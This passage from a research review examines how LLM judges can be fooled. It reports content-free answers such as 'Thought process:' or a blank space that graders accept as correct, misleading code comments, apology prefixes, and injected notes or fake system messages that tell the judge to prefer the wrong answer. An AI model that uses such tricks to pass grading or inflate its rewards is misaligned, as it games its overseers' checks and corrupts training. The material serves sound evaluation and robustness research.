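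*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) measured errors on correct answers and found that removing the question reduced them. Its judge looked for false statements in answers from the HaluEval dataset, without a source text to check them against. The judge wrongly flagged 54% of correct answers when the prompt included the question, and 20% when it saw only the answer. Removing the question also raised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on correct and incorrect answers, by 0.145. The researchers had predicted the opposite. They suggest that the question brought out the judge's own belief about the answer, which it then used as a reference. This supports the idea that judges answer the question themselves, although the question made this judge too strict, whereas it seems to make Qwen2.5-72B too lenient.

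Solving the question can also keep a judge from accepting wrong answers. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied judges that graded wrong solutions to GSM8K problems without a reference answer. When the prompt told the judge to recompute the answer, its false positive rate was still 71.9%. The rate fell to 1.2% when the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the candidate's. The judge's own answer helped because the judge compared it with the response, whereas in the mechanism that Zhao and colleagues propose, the harm comes from comparing it with the reference.

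Greater mathematical ability does not inevitably bring the problem back. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 2026 model from the developer of Qwen2.5-72B, on 471 mathematics problems with 14 strings such as a lone bracket or "Thought process:". The model accepted essentially only one of the strings. It is presumably better at solving problems than Qwen2.5-72B, so it must either solve fewer of them while grading or keep its solutions from affecting its verdicts.

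### An experiment that could decide it

Replacing the question with an unrelated one of similar length would show whether the question's content matters or only its presence. If acceptance stayed high, the cause would be the length or layout of the prompt. If it fell, the judge must be relating the question to the reference. This test still wouldn't distinguish the strict version of the hypothesis from the looser one, because an unrelated question also makes the reference look implausible.

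An evaluator could separate those by first asking the judge to solve every question without seeing the reference, then sorting the questions by whether it succeeded. Within one benchmark, a judge that answers the questions itself should accept content-free answers mainly on the questions it solved. Those questions may differ in other ways, such as having simpler references, so it would help to vary the reference too. The predictions below all concern a content-free response.

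| Question and reference in the prompt | Judge solves the question | Judge only finds the reference plausible | Prompt length or layout is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question it can solve, correct reference | YES | YES | YES |
| Unrelated question, same reference | NO | mostly NO | YES |
| Question it can solve, plausible but wrong reference | NO | YES | YES |
| Question it gets wrong, correct reference | NO | YES | YES |
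| Question it gets wrong, its own wrong answer as reference | YES | YES | YES |

Each condition also needs ordinary correct and incorrect responses, to show whether the judge has become stricter overall. Researchers should run the solving test both with and without written working, because a judge that has to write out its steps to reach the answer may not have the answer available when it outputs a single word.

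Telling the judge not to solve the question is a weaker test. The prompt in *VerifyBench* (2025) includes this instruction, as does the prompt Zhao and colleagues used for General-Verifier. General-Verifier still accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer on most AIME questions. Either it ignored the instruction or its errors didn't come from solving the questions itself, and the false positive rate can't be used to distinguish the two.

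Measurements inside the model might show whether larger judges answer the question themselves. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, on the internal activations of 50 open-weight judges. On LLMBar, a set of answer pairs with human labels, the judges' verdicts agreed with the labels 45.6% of the time, while the probes reached 84.6%. A similar probe could test whether Qwen2.5-72B's activations encode the fact that a response is empty, and whether they encode the solution to the question before the model outputs YES. Nobody appears to have done this for content-free answers. A successful probe would only show that the information was present. To test whether the judge uses it, researchers would also need to alter the activations and see whether the verdict changed.

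### When a grader needs the question

Zhao and colleagues recommend leaving the question out when grading mathematics, and advise caution elsewhere. This works best when the reference is self-contained. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) left the question out of its prompt for grading science olympiad answers, whose references are single numbers, formulas, compound names or short phrases. Without the question, the judge can still check that 6.69 and 6.7 agree to one decimal place.

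Other answers match only in the context of the question. *From Accuracy to Robustness* gives the example of 0.5π and 90°, which are equivalent as angles in a geometry problem, and includes the question in its trained verifiers' prompts to supply this context. If the reference is "3 hours" and the response is "180", the judge has to know whether the question asked for minutes. If a multiple-choice reference is "C" and the response writes out the option's text, the judge has to see the options. Open-ended questions are harder still, because the judge has to decide whether two differently worded paragraphs agree on the point that was asked about. Removing the question also helped Qwen2.5-72B least on open-ended questions.

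## Step-by-step reasoning with five votes in reference-based grading

If a judge outputs YES without properly considering the response, possible remedies are to make it write out the comparison before its verdict, or to collect several verdicts and keep the most common one. Zhao and colleagues tested the two together. They had some reason to expect an improvement, because earlier research had found large gains from both, though with judges that had no reference answer.

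### Gains without a reference answer

In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's small Gemma models to check solutions to math problems. A separate model wrote several solutions to each problem, and the verifier scored them. The top-scoring solution counted as the final answer, so a better verifier led to more solved problems.

The simpler verifier read the problem and a solution, then answered "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" Its score was the probability it gave to "Yes". The reasoning verifier first wrote a step-by-step check of the solution. The researchers sampled 32 such checks and averaged the resulting probabilities:

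score = (1/32) · Σ P(Yes | problem, solution, check i)

They call this majority voting, but it gives more weight to more confident verdicts instead of just counting YES and NO labels.

The written check can catch an error that a conventional classifier misses. In one problem, Tim cancels a $60 cable package and subscribes to Netflix for $10, plus Hulu and Disney Plus, which cost $10 each less 20% for taking both. The solution applied the $10 price to the pair instead of to each service, which gave a cost of $8 for both and a total saving of $42. A conventional classifier gave this wrong solution a score of 0.999, while the reasoning verifier calculated that the pair costs $16 and gave the solution 0.0015.

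When a 9-billion-parameter Gemma verifier chose among solutions from Gemini 1.0 Pro, the share of GSM8K problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%. Zhang and colleagues also tested a simpler verifier without reasoning. It did about as well as the conventional classifier or slightly better, and adding reasoning improved the results substantially. More votes helped at all three model sizes, and two were enough to beat a single greedy check.

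There are good reasons to doubt that these gains carry over to reference-based grading of empty answers. The verifiers had been trained to write useful checks, and Gemini 1.0 Pro, a more capable model, did worse than the Gemma verifiers when it received only a step-by-step prompt and 32 votes. The wrong answers were also genuine attempts with mistakes that took work to find. A judge with a reference answer has much less to work out, and almost nothing when the response is a colon. Gupta and Joshi found similarly narrow testing throughout the 58 studies they surveyed, where researchers had tried most remedies against only one kind of error.

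### The same remedy with a reference answer

Zhao and colleagues changed their standard prompt to make the judge "reason step by step to explicitly explain" its comparison, then put YES or NO on a new line. They kept the instruction to output NO for unclear or incomplete responses. They sampled five outputs per input at temperature 0.2 and took the majority verdict. The baseline was the earlier experiment, in which the judge gave a single verdict with greedy decoding and no reasoning.

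The experiment used two Qwen and two LLaMA judges, with the same ten content-free strings and five benchmarks as before. Each cell shows the average percentage of content-free answers accepted, first with a single direct verdict and then with reasoning and five votes.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA3-70B | LLaMA3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-subject RLVR | 51.4 → 5.3 | 9.0 → 34.6 | 66.2 → 43.4 | 55.0 → 30.8 |
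| NaturalReasoning | 62.3 → 34.5 | 15.2 → 23.9 | 76.6 → 66.8 | 83.0 → 48.4 |
| GSM8K | 87.6 → 95.5 | 12.8 → 87.6 | 83.4 → 96.7 | 79.1 → 77.9 |
| MATH | 78.7 → 81.0 | 22.1 → 51.6 | 87.7 → 82.8 | 85.6 → 42.5 |
| AIME | 54.0 → 38.1 | 3.9 → 4.2 | 89.1 → 57.4 | 82.0 → 7.9 |
| Average | 66.8 → 50.9 | 12.6 → 40.4 | 80.6 → 69.4 | 76.9 → 41.5 |

The rate fell in 12 of the 20 comparisons and rose in eight. Zhao and colleagues put these results under the heading "Inference-time Strategies Fail to Enhance the Robustness", which seems a little harsh, since three of the four judges improved on average. They conclude, more carefully, that the effect depends heavily on the model and the domain.

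Qwen2.5-7B, which had been by far the most robust of the four, was the exception. Its rate rose on every benchmark, and its average more than tripled. On GSM8K it accepted a blank space as the answer to 91.3% of the questions, up from 14.4%. Using this method with Qwen2.5-7B as a training reward for easy mathematics would require five written explanations per answer and make the reward much easier to exploit.

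With step-by-step reasoning and five votes, the gap between the 72B and 7B Qwen models also shrank, from 54 points to 10.5. On Multi-subject RLVR the order reversed, and the 7B model accepted more than six times as many content-free answers as the 72B model.

Zhao and colleagues summarise the results by domain, reporting that in mathematics the new method tended to raise the rate for Qwen models and lower it for LLaMA models. Difficulty seems to describe the mathematics results better, since for all four judges the change was least favourable on GSM8K, better on MATH and best on AIME. Qwen2.5-7B's rate rose by 75 points on GSM8K, 30 on MATH and almost nothing on AIME, while LLaMA3-8B's fell by 1, 43 and 74 points.

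Some of the improvements may be artefacts. Because the test contains no correct answers, the fall from 51.4% to 5.3% on Multi-subject RLVR could partly reflect a stricter judge. Long explanations of AIME problems may also have hit the length limit before reaching a verdict, which the software would have counted as NO. Reporting how often the parser found a verdict in these runs would show whether this happened.

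### Three changes at once

A more basic flaw in the comparison is that Zhao and colleagues changed the prompt, the temperature and the number of votes between the baseline and the new method, so the differences in the table can't be attributed to any one of these changes. Separating the effect of reasoning from that of voting requires testing four configurations (with and without reasoning, each with and without voting), and the experiment covered only two.

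| | One verdict | Five votes |
|---|---|---|
| YES or NO only | tested, at temperature 0 | not tested |
| Reasoning first | not tested | tested, at temperature 0.2 |

If all four cells used temperature 0.2, comparing the rows would show the effect of reasoning, and comparing the columns would show the effect of voting. Voting might well have a different effect with reasoning than without it, because written explanations vary more from sample to sample than a single word does. Keeping the original greedy run as a fifth configuration would show the effect of temperature.

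Filling the gaps would take little work. The rate for a single reasoned verdict is the share of YES verdicts among the five reasoned outputs, which the researchers already have. For the direct prompt, they could calculate the result of five votes from the probability of YES, without sampling anything.

Until someone does this, we can roughly estimate the answer from the low temperature. Suppose a judge with the direct prompt gives YES a probability of 60% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.2 that becomes 88%, and a majority of five votes is YES about 99% of the time, which matches the greedy verdict. Voting on direct verdicts at this temperature should therefore reproduce the greedy result except when YES and NO are almost equally likely.

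Reasoned outputs can diverge more, since a different word early in an explanation may change the rest. But combining votes can explain only part of the rise in accepted content-free answers. A majority of five needs at least three YES verdicts. Qwen2.5-7B's majority accepted 87.6% of the content-free answers on GSM8K, so at least three fifths of 87.6%, or 52.6%, of the individual verdicts must have been YES. With the direct prompt, the rate was 12.8%. At least about 40 points of the 75-point rise were therefore present before any votes were combined.

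The same reasoning applies to the largest fall. LLaMA3-8B's majority accepted 7.9% of the answers on AIME, so at most 45% of its individual verdicts can have been YES, compared with 82.0% under the direct prompt. To reach either limit, the votes would have to split three to two nearly every time the majority accepted an answer (or, for LLaMA3-8B, rejected one), which is very unlikely at temperature 0.2. Voting probably contributed much less than these limits allow.

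The step-by-step prompt therefore probably caused most of the large rises and falls. This inference does not extend to small changes such as Qwen2.5-72B's rises of 8 points on GSM8K and 2 on MATH, which could have come from the prompt, the votes or the temperature.

The prompt alone changed in more than one way. The new version dropped the demand for a one-word output and repeated the request to explain the comparison. A useful control would ask for the verdict first and the explanation afterwards, which would keep the wording nearly the same but prevent the explanation from influencing the verdict.

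### How reasoning could push the rate both ways

Writing out the comparison lets a judge solve the question itself, which would help explain why the rate rose most on easy problems. In the problem about Ali's money, a small judge that must answer in one word can hardly do the sum, so it may just compare "Solution" with 71 and find that they differ. With room to write, it can work out 71 and match that to the reference. When it cannot solve a contest problem, it may go back to the response and find no answer there.

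Some published figures fit this account surprisingly well. *From Accuracy to Robustness* reports that the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, before instruction tuning, solved 88.2% of GSM8K, 64.6% of a 500-problem sample of MATH and 0.3% of the 2024 AIME. When the instruction-tuned version judged answers using step-by-step reasoning and five votes, it accepted content-free answers on 87.6%, 51.6% and 4.2% of questions from the same three sources. When it gave its verdicts directly, the rates were 12.8%, 22.1% and 3.9%, which do not track the solve rates. The close match is partly luck, because the solve rates and acceptance rates come from different versions of the model and different sets of MATH and AIME questions.

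The results for individual strings are perhaps better evidence. With reasoning, the choice of string hardly mattered on GSM8K. LLaMA3-70B accepted each of the ten strings between 96.1% and 97.0% of the time, and Qwen2.5-72B accepted each between 92.3% and 97.0% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B never accepted the Japanese word for "solution" on GSM8K when it gave direct verdicts, but with reasoning it accepted the word on 70.9% of the questions. A judge whose verdict barely depends on the response is probably comparing the reference with something else, such as its own working.

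On Multi-subject RLVR, the acceptance rate still depended on the response. Qwen2.5-7B accepted the Chinese word for "solution" 5.9% of the time and "Let's solve this problem step by step." 53.0% of the time. A different mechanism may explain this. *From Accuracy to Robustness* argues that an attacker can steer a judge's intermediate text, for example with a response that begins "As an AI assistant, I know the answer is correct". An opener that introduces a solution might likewise lead the judge to continue as if one had followed. This doesn't explain the GSM8K results, where a blank space worked as well as any opener.

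Solving the question does not explain all of these acceptances either. LLaMA3-70B still accepted 57.4% of the content-free answers on AIME, surely more than the share of those problems it could solve unaided. The judge has the reference in its prompt, so it can write a few plausible steps towards the known answer and then declare a match, which takes much less mathematical ability than finding the answer. If this happens, the close fit between Qwen2.5-7B's acceptance and solving rates is weaker evidence that it accepts answers because it solves the questions.

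Reasoning could lower the rate by making the judge state what the response contains. A judge that has just written that the solution process consists of a colon is less likely to answer YES. This may explain the lower rate for Qwen2.5-72B on Multi-subject RLVR. It is less clear why the same prompt raised the rate for Qwen2.5-7B there. The smaller model may write worse comparisons, but confirming that would require checking its transcripts.

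Written reasoning does not always lead a judge to accept empty answers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Qwen2.5-72B wrote its reasoning before giving a single greedy verdict on 471 mathematics problems, and it accepted only 0.4% of responses made of empty symbols such as a lone bracket. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the same model accepted 81.0% of content-free answers on MATH with reasoning and five votes. The most obvious difference is that the first prompt left out the question, which the researchers did to "reduce overthinking". The prompt also included an instruction to reject nonsensical answers, and the two experiments used different problems and empty answers, so the comparison is only suggestive. But it fits the idea that reasoning is risky mainly when the judge has a question to solve.

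Reading the judges' explanations would test this more directly. *Variation in Verification* (2025) includes a prompt that asks a second model whether a judge fully or partly solved the problem itself while evaluating an answer, or only inspected the candidate. Researchers could apply it to the reasoned outputs and check whether false positives are concentrated in those where the judge produced its own solution. The prompt would need some changes for reference-based grading, because it counts any statement of the correct answer as a sign of solving, and a judge with a reference can copy the answer.

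### An experiment that adds the votes separately

*Judging Against the Reference* comes closest to separating the effects of step-by-step reasoning and voting. Its experiments with false reference answers tested GPT-4o with a standard prompt, with step-by-step reasoning, and with majority voting over step-by-step outputs. They did not test the fourth combination, majority voting over direct verdicts.

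The measure is how many percentage points of accuracy the judge loses when a false reference replaces the true one, so lower is better. Besides the random false references, the researchers used plausible ones that GPT-5 wrote for each question.

| Dataset and false reference | Standard prompt | Reasoning | Reasoning and votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open, random | 37.3 | 40.3 | 42.7 |
| SciQ, random | 48.7 | 66.2 | 65.4 |
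| PopQA, random | 27.1 | 15.7 | 16.7 |
| FreshQA, random | 32.8 | 35.0 | 39.6 |
| NQ-Open, plausible | 13.0 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| SciQ, plausible | 22.0 | 17.8 | 11.8 |
| PopQA, plausible | 10.9 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| FreshQA, plausible | 8.4 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

Reasoning raised or lowered the loss by about 7 points on average, and adding votes changed it by a further 2. Reasoning had the larger effect in six of the eight rows. The exceptions were SciQ with plausible references, where votes reduced the loss by 6 points, and FreshQA with random references, where votes increased it by almost 5. This supports the inference that the prompt accounted for most of the change in the earlier experiment, although GPT-4o was not one of the four judges there and the test contained no empty answers.

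Reasoning again had mixed effects, helping on all four datasets when the false reference was plausible but hurting on three of them when it was random. The researchers suggest that a judge that reasons is more likely to override a reference that strongly conflicts with its knowledge. They read 50 explanations from random-reference cases that the judge had graded correctly with the standard prompt but incorrectly with reasoning. In all 50, the judge had explicitly relied on its own knowledge over the reference. Because the researchers selected only cases where reasoning had led to the wrong verdict, the sample doesn't show how often this happens.

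*Task Matters* (2025) describes the same tendency on a smaller scale, using 50 hand-annotated answers. When GPT-4o, grading against a supplied answer, disagreed with the human annotators, it leaned towards its prior beliefs.

False references and content-free answers mostly led to opposite errors. GPT-4o tended to reject responses that matched a reference it believed to be false, whereas the Qwen and LLaMA judges accepted content-free answers. Both errors could occur if reasoning makes a judge give more weight to its own answer to the question. Its verdict would then tend towards YES when that answer agrees with the reference and towards NO when it doesn't, whatever the response contains.

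*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) measures the effect of voting more cleanly. It compares majority votes with a single sampled verdict instead of a greedy one, which avoids mixing the effect of extra votes with that of switching from greedy decoding to sampling. Voting helped, but with diminishing returns, and the researchers recommend starting with three to five votes. Their judges checked whether the work of AI agents met a list of criteria, so the gains apply to ordinary grading mistakes. Five votes would do little for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K if most of its reasoned verdicts on a blank space were already YES.

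## Model size and misleading cues when judges compare or score answers

Even without a reference answer, superficial cues can change which answer a judge prefers or what score it gives. Researchers disagree about whether larger models resist these cues better. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that larger judges change their scores less when the prompt changes in irrelevant ways, and they recommend a powerful model for important evaluations. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, concluded that robustness is "largely independent of model scale" and that larger models may sometimes be more susceptible.

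The two groups disagree partly because they tested different cues, but also because some of the published measures depend as much on a judge's initial accuracy as on how strongly the cue affected the judge.

### Reversing the answer order

Yang and colleagues compared four Qwen3 models, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, with four releases of another company's model, MiniMax M2 to M2.7. They tested all eight on LLMBar's 419 answer pairs, which are deliberately difficult. Reversing the order of the answers changed 32.0% of Qwen3-1.7B's verdicts and 11.7% to 14.7% of the MiniMax models' verdicts. When the researchers added a fixed string of harmless padding to answers, measured verbosity bias was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for MiniMax.

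Stronger judges were clearly less affected here, but the comparison pits the smallest Qwen model against models from a different company, so it doesn't isolate the effect of size. The results within the Qwen family mostly concern accuracy. On LLMBar, accuracy rose from 46.3% at 1.7B to 61.7% at 4B and 67.8% at 32B. On PandaLM, a broader set of answer pairs, the 32B model did no better than the 1.7B model (76.9% versus 77.9%).

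Yang and colleagues tested whether accuracy differed significantly between each model and the next, running 18 tests across the two families. A few of these would probably look significant by chance, so they applied the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. Only the difference between the 1.7B and 4B models remained significant, on both LLMBar and a sample from Chatbot Arena. No MiniMax release was significantly more accurate than the one before it, even without the correction.

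Across the eight judges, higher accuracy on LLMBar went with fewer flips, with a correlation of −0.957. Some of this is arithmetic. When one answer is better and the verdict flips, the judge is right in one order and wrong in the other, so each flip accounts for half an error. If a is the judge's accuracy averaged over both orders, then

flip rate ≤ 2 · (1 − a)

A judge with 90% accuracy can flip on at most 20% of pairs, and one with 60% accuracy on up to 80%, no matter how strongly it favors one position when unsure. A lower flip rate may therefore mean only that the judge is unsure less often.

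Many of the stable verdicts were also wrong. If Qwen3-1.7B was about equally accurate in both answer orders, it must have chosen the worse answer both times on roughly 38% of the LLMBar pairs.

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) reports how often verdicts flip for three sizes of Kev, an open decision model. A decision model answers a yes/no or multiple-choice question with probabilities and writes no text. On 350 pairs from JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, reversing the order of the answers changed 68.0% of verdicts at 0.8B, 38.6% at 4B and 38.3% at 9B. Random guessing would give about 50%, so the smallest model was mostly choosing by position. As with Qwen3's accuracy, the clear improvement came at the small end of the size range.

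In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) found no consistent advantage for larger judges. They asked 11 models which of two responses was safer, or whether the two were tied. The models came from five families, with a larger and a smaller one from each. They used 576 prompts about topics such as self-harm and misinformation, and 2,303 pairs of responses from various models.

They measured position bias in two ways. In the first test, the judge compared two identical responses, so the right verdict was always a tie. In the second, the responses came from two different models, and the researchers measured how much swapping their order changed the models' win rates. Positive numbers in the table mean the judge favored the first position, and negative numbers mean it favored the second. Each cell gives the larger judge's result first.

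| Judges (larger / smaller) | Identical responses | Responses from two models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B / 8B | 9 / 64 | 18 / 4 |
| Command R Plus / Command R | 0 / −36 | 13 / 0 |
| Mistral Large / Mistral 8x7B | 0 / 1 | −12 / −1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet / Haiku | −1 / −11 | −16 / −29 |
| GPT-4o / GPT-4o mini | 0 / 1 | −15 / −23 |

With identical responses, the larger judge did at least as well as the smaller one in every family. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest that larger judges are better at noticing that the two texts are the same. That skill doesn't help when the texts differ, as they did in the second test, where the smaller judge was less biased in three families and the larger one in two. For Llama 3, the 70B model did better in the first test and the 8B model did better in the second, so someone who ran only one test would choose a different model depending on which test it was.

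The second test is closer to how people use judges, but it measures how position changes overall win rates, not how often verdicts flip. A judge that favours the first position on some pairs and the second on others could flip often and still score zero, because the two preferences cancel. Mistral 8x7B's score of −1 therefore shows only that position had little effect on the overall win rates it produced.

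### Reordering the scoring rubric

When a judge scores one answer at a time, there is no answer order to reverse, but the prompt contains other arbitrary choices. Li and colleagues used a prompt that described what each score from 1 to 5 means. They listed the descriptions from 5 down to 1 or in random order, and separately replaced the numbers with letter grades or Roman numerals. The answer and the meaning of the scores stayed the same. They ran every judge at temperature zero and counted how many scores changed.

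The best evidence about size comes from the two Qwen3 models, which belong to the same generation. On BiGGen Bench, a set of 2,780 responses, reversing the rubric changed 46.2% of Qwen3-8B's scores, 28.6% of Qwen3-32B's and 23.6% of GPT-4o's. Most changes were by a single point. Across the four prompt changes and four datasets, the 32B model changed fewer scores than the 8B model in 13 of 16 comparisons. The largest exception was on MT-Bench, where using Roman numerals changed 51.9% of the 32B model's scores and 40.3% of the 8B model's.

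This is fairly good evidence that Qwen3 32B is more stable than Qwen3 8B, but it doesn't extend well to other companies' models. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and Mistral-Small has 24 billion, yet DeepSeek-V3 changed more of its scores under all four prompt changes on Vicuna Bench, a set of 320 responses. With the rubric in random order, DeepSeek-V3 changed 39.1% of its scores and Mistral-Small changed 22.8%.

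A judge's scores can be unstable without becoming less accurate. Reversing the rubric's order changed nearly half of Qwen3-8B's scores on BiGGen Bench, but their rank correlation with human scores rose slightly, from 0.509 to 0.522.

This matters more for another of Li and colleagues' tests, which added an example answer that deserved full marks. On BiGGen Bench, the example changed 36.5% of Qwen3-8B's scores, 37.6% of Qwen3-32B's and 45.5% of GPT-4o's, so the most capable judge now looked the least stable. But the example is useful information, and the judges scored most accurately when they had one. GPT-4o may have changed more scores because it made better use of the example. A flip rate measures a lack of robustness only when the judge should ignore the change.

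### Judges with little accuracy to lose

Researchers usually choose the cues for such tests in advance. In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find new ones. A teacher model, Qwen2.5-72B, rewrites the worse answer in a pair to add a known cue while trying to keep the answer wrong. The judge under test compares the answers and explains its verdict. The teacher reads the judge's explanations for its wrong verdicts and proposes further cues that may have caused them. The researchers then add each proposed cue to the worse answers in JudgeBench and confirm it if the judge's error rate rises. One cue they found was novelty, where a judge overvalues unusual information.

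They ran this procedure on seven judges, including three sizes of Qwen2.5.

| | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cues | 48 | 27 | 19 |
| Error rate without added cues | 48.6% | 43.4% | 37.7% |
| Average error rate with confirmed cues | 53.1% | 48.1% | 47.8% |
| Increase (percentage points) | 4.5 | 4.7 | 10.1 |

Misleading cues raised the error rate about twice as much at 14B as at 7B, and almost eliminated the larger model's advantage. This suggests that the larger judge was more affected by bias, whereas Lai and colleagues conclude from the number of confirmed cues that stronger judges are less affected.

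Neither measure compares small and large judges entirely fairly. The 1.5B judge was nearly guessing before the researchers added any cues, and they point out that a cue has little effect on verdicts that are already close to random, so the increase in error looks small. Its long list of confirmed cues may also be inflated, because any increase in the error rate was enough to confirm a cue. A rewrite that only reshuffled a guessing judge's verdicts would pass that test about half the time. The researchers also tested each judge on its own list of cues, so the averages don't compare the same cues at different sizes.

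Cues that mislead a small judge can also mislead a much stronger one. Lai and colleagues used ten cues they had found with Qwen2.5-1.5B to build a harder benchmark of 1,178 pairs, on which GPT-4o chose the wrong answer 74.7% of the time. That rate overstates how often the cues would mislead GPT-4o in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only pairs that Qwen3-32B got wrong with the answers in both orders. Doubao-Seed-1.6, a ByteDance model, was wrong on only 20.4% of the same pairs.

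Differences in starting accuracy also affect the main evidence that larger judges are more susceptible. Moon and colleagues asked six models whether programs correctly solved a task. They used 200 beginner-level contest problems in each of five programming languages, with one correct and one wrong program per problem. The judges had no reference solution or test cases and wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

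The most damaging cue was two or three comments that misdescribed what the program does. Comments don't affect how a program runs, so the right verdict stayed the same. Moon and colleagues measured the average absolute change in accuracy across correct and wrong programs in all five languages. The change was 20.8 percentage points for GPT-4o and 16.1 for GPT-4o mini, and 19.1 for LLaMA-3.1-70B and 11.7 for LLaMA-3.1-8B. In both families, the larger model's accuracy changed more.

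But the 8B judge accepted only 21% of correct programs without added comments, so its acceptance rate could fall by at most 21 points, compared with 86 for GPT-4o. The measure also counts every change as a failure. The misleading comments made judges reject more of both the correct and the wrong programs, which improved their accuracy on the wrong ones.

The results look different when the two kinds of program are separated. The table shows averages over the five languages, calculated from the published results, first without the misleading comments and then with them.

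| Judge | Accepts correct programs | Accepts wrong programs | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% → 62% | 40% → 23% | 0.46 → 0.39 |
| GPT-4o mini | 44% → 18% | 10% → 4% | 0.33 → 0.14 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 53% → 25% | 21% → 10% | 0.32 → 0.15 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 21% → 5% | 10% → 3% | 0.11 → 0.02 |

Measured by J, GPT-4o kept 84% of its ability to tell correct programs from wrong ones, and GPT-4o mini kept 43%. LLaMA-3.1-70B kept about half, and the 8B model kept hardly any. On this measure, the larger judge was more robust in both families, although the published averages suggest the opposite.

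I wouldn't read too much into J either, because a proportional measure favours judges that start high. Odds are arguably a fairer scale for judges with such different starting points. For example, a judge that accepts 80% of correct programs has odds of 4 to 1. The misleading comments divided the odds of accepting a correct program by 3.9 for GPT-4o, 3.5 for GPT-4o mini, 3.3 for LLaMA-3.1-70B and 5.6 for LLaMA-3.1-8B. The effect was about equally strong on the first three judges and somewhat stronger on the smallest.

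On the published measure, the result is different for another cue. When the researchers put the comment "correct code" at the top of each program, accuracy changed by an average of 24.7 points for LLaMA-3.1-70B and 28.7 for the 8B model. The changes work out at about 8.7 points for GPT-4o and 9.5 for GPT-4o mini. In both families, the smaller model's accuracy changed slightly more.

When a judge supplies training rewards, the rate at which it accepts wrong programs matters most. The "correct code" comment raised this rate from 21% to 43% for LLaMA-3.1-70B and from 10% to 34% for the 8B model. GPT-4o's rate rose less, from 40% to 51%, but was still the highest of the four. GPT-4o would therefore reward more wrong programs during training than GPT-4o mini, which accepted 18% with the same comment.

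### Changing the test or the verdict format

Apologies had the largest effect in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's study. They put the sentence "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this." before a response and left the rest unchanged, including any harmful content. The correct verdict was always a tie, but when GPT-4 Turbo compared a response with its apologetic copy, the copy's win rate was 97 percentage points higher than its loss rate (98 in the paper's abstract).

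The apology was the only difference between the responses in that test, so the result doesn't mean that an apology would overturn almost every real verdict. When the researchers added it to all of one model's responses and compared them with another model's, GPT-4 Turbo's win rates moved by 15 points, which is still enough to change which model looks safer.

Which size looks better again depends on the test. With responses from two different models, the apology shifted Llama 3 8B's win rates by 12 points and the 70B model's by 6. With otherwise identical responses, the 8B model's net preference for the apology was 48 points and the 70B model's was 66. The smaller Llama model therefore did better on identical responses and worse on responses from different models, the reverse of the result for position. In three other families, the smaller judge's win rates also shifted more on responses from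 different models, while GPT-4o's and GPT-4o mini's shifted by nearly the same amount, 13 and 12 points.

The larger judge usually agreed with human raters more often, but Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that judges with higher agreement were not reliably more robust. Agreement alone would therefore not have been enough to choose between judges.

Subramanian's experiment with the three Kev models changes the format of the verdict instead. It uses 150 pairs from JudgeBench and 150 from LLMBar. The wrong answer in each pair ends with a note to the evaluator claiming that the answer has been checked against the reference solution and should be rated as the better one. The judge's instructions say to ignore such claims. The experiment measures the harmful flip rate, which counts only verdicts that were right without the note.

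In the direct-choice format, the judge sees both answers and picks one. In the checklist format, it sees one answer at a time and responds to yes/no questions. Six are general, such as whether the answer follows every instruction, and three to six are specific to the task. Claude Haiku 5.5 writes the specific questions without solving the problem. Each answer's score is the average of the judge's responses, and the answer with the higher score wins.

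| Verdict format | Kev 0.8B | Kev 4B | Kev 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct choice | 23% | 32% | 36% |
| Checklist | 42% | 24% | 16% |

In the table, larger models are less vulnerable with a checklist and more vulnerable with direct choice, but the evidence for the direct-choice trend is weaker. With direct choice, Kev 0.8B was right on 54.0% of JudgeBench pairs and 48.4% of LLMBar pairs, so many of its correct verdicts were lucky guesses, and its 23% rate is weak evidence about robustness. The rates for the 4B and 9B models, 32% and 36%, are each based on roughly 200 initially correct verdicts, so sampling error alone could easily produce the four-point difference.

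With the checklist, the smallest model was right on about 60% of pairs, which is poor but better than guessing. The drop in error rate from 42% to 24% is too large to be chance, but the further drop to 16% is borderline for a sample this size. It is safer to conclude that larger models did better with the checklist but showed no visible benefit with direct choice.

Another result for Kev 4B helps explain why the checklist works. When the model saw each answer separately but gave it a single quality score, the note reversed 33.0% of correct verdicts, almost the same as with direct choice. Separating the answers is therefore not enough. The checklist's specific questions probably reduce the note's effect, perhaps because a general claim that an answer is correct has less bearing on whether it covers every part of the request. A larger model may then be better able to answer those questions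 from the text.

The benefit doesn't extend to every cue. Subramanian also tried a fake system message that ordered the judge to select the wrong answer. With the checklist, this message reversed 3.6% of correct verdicts at 4B and 8.4% at 9B. A plain statement in the answer that it was correct reversed about 12% at both sizes.

In two other pairs of decision models, the larger model was less affected by the note, both with direct choice and with the checklist. With direct choice, the note reversed 40.4% of correct verdicts for Cloudflare's Clef-flash (9B parameters) and 17.7% for Clef (27B). For Perplexity's two models, the rates were 16.7% at 4.5B and 4.7% at 27B. The models in each pair may differ in training as well as size, but these results make it unlikely that direct choice generally makes larger judges more vulnerable.

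### Which comparisons isolate size

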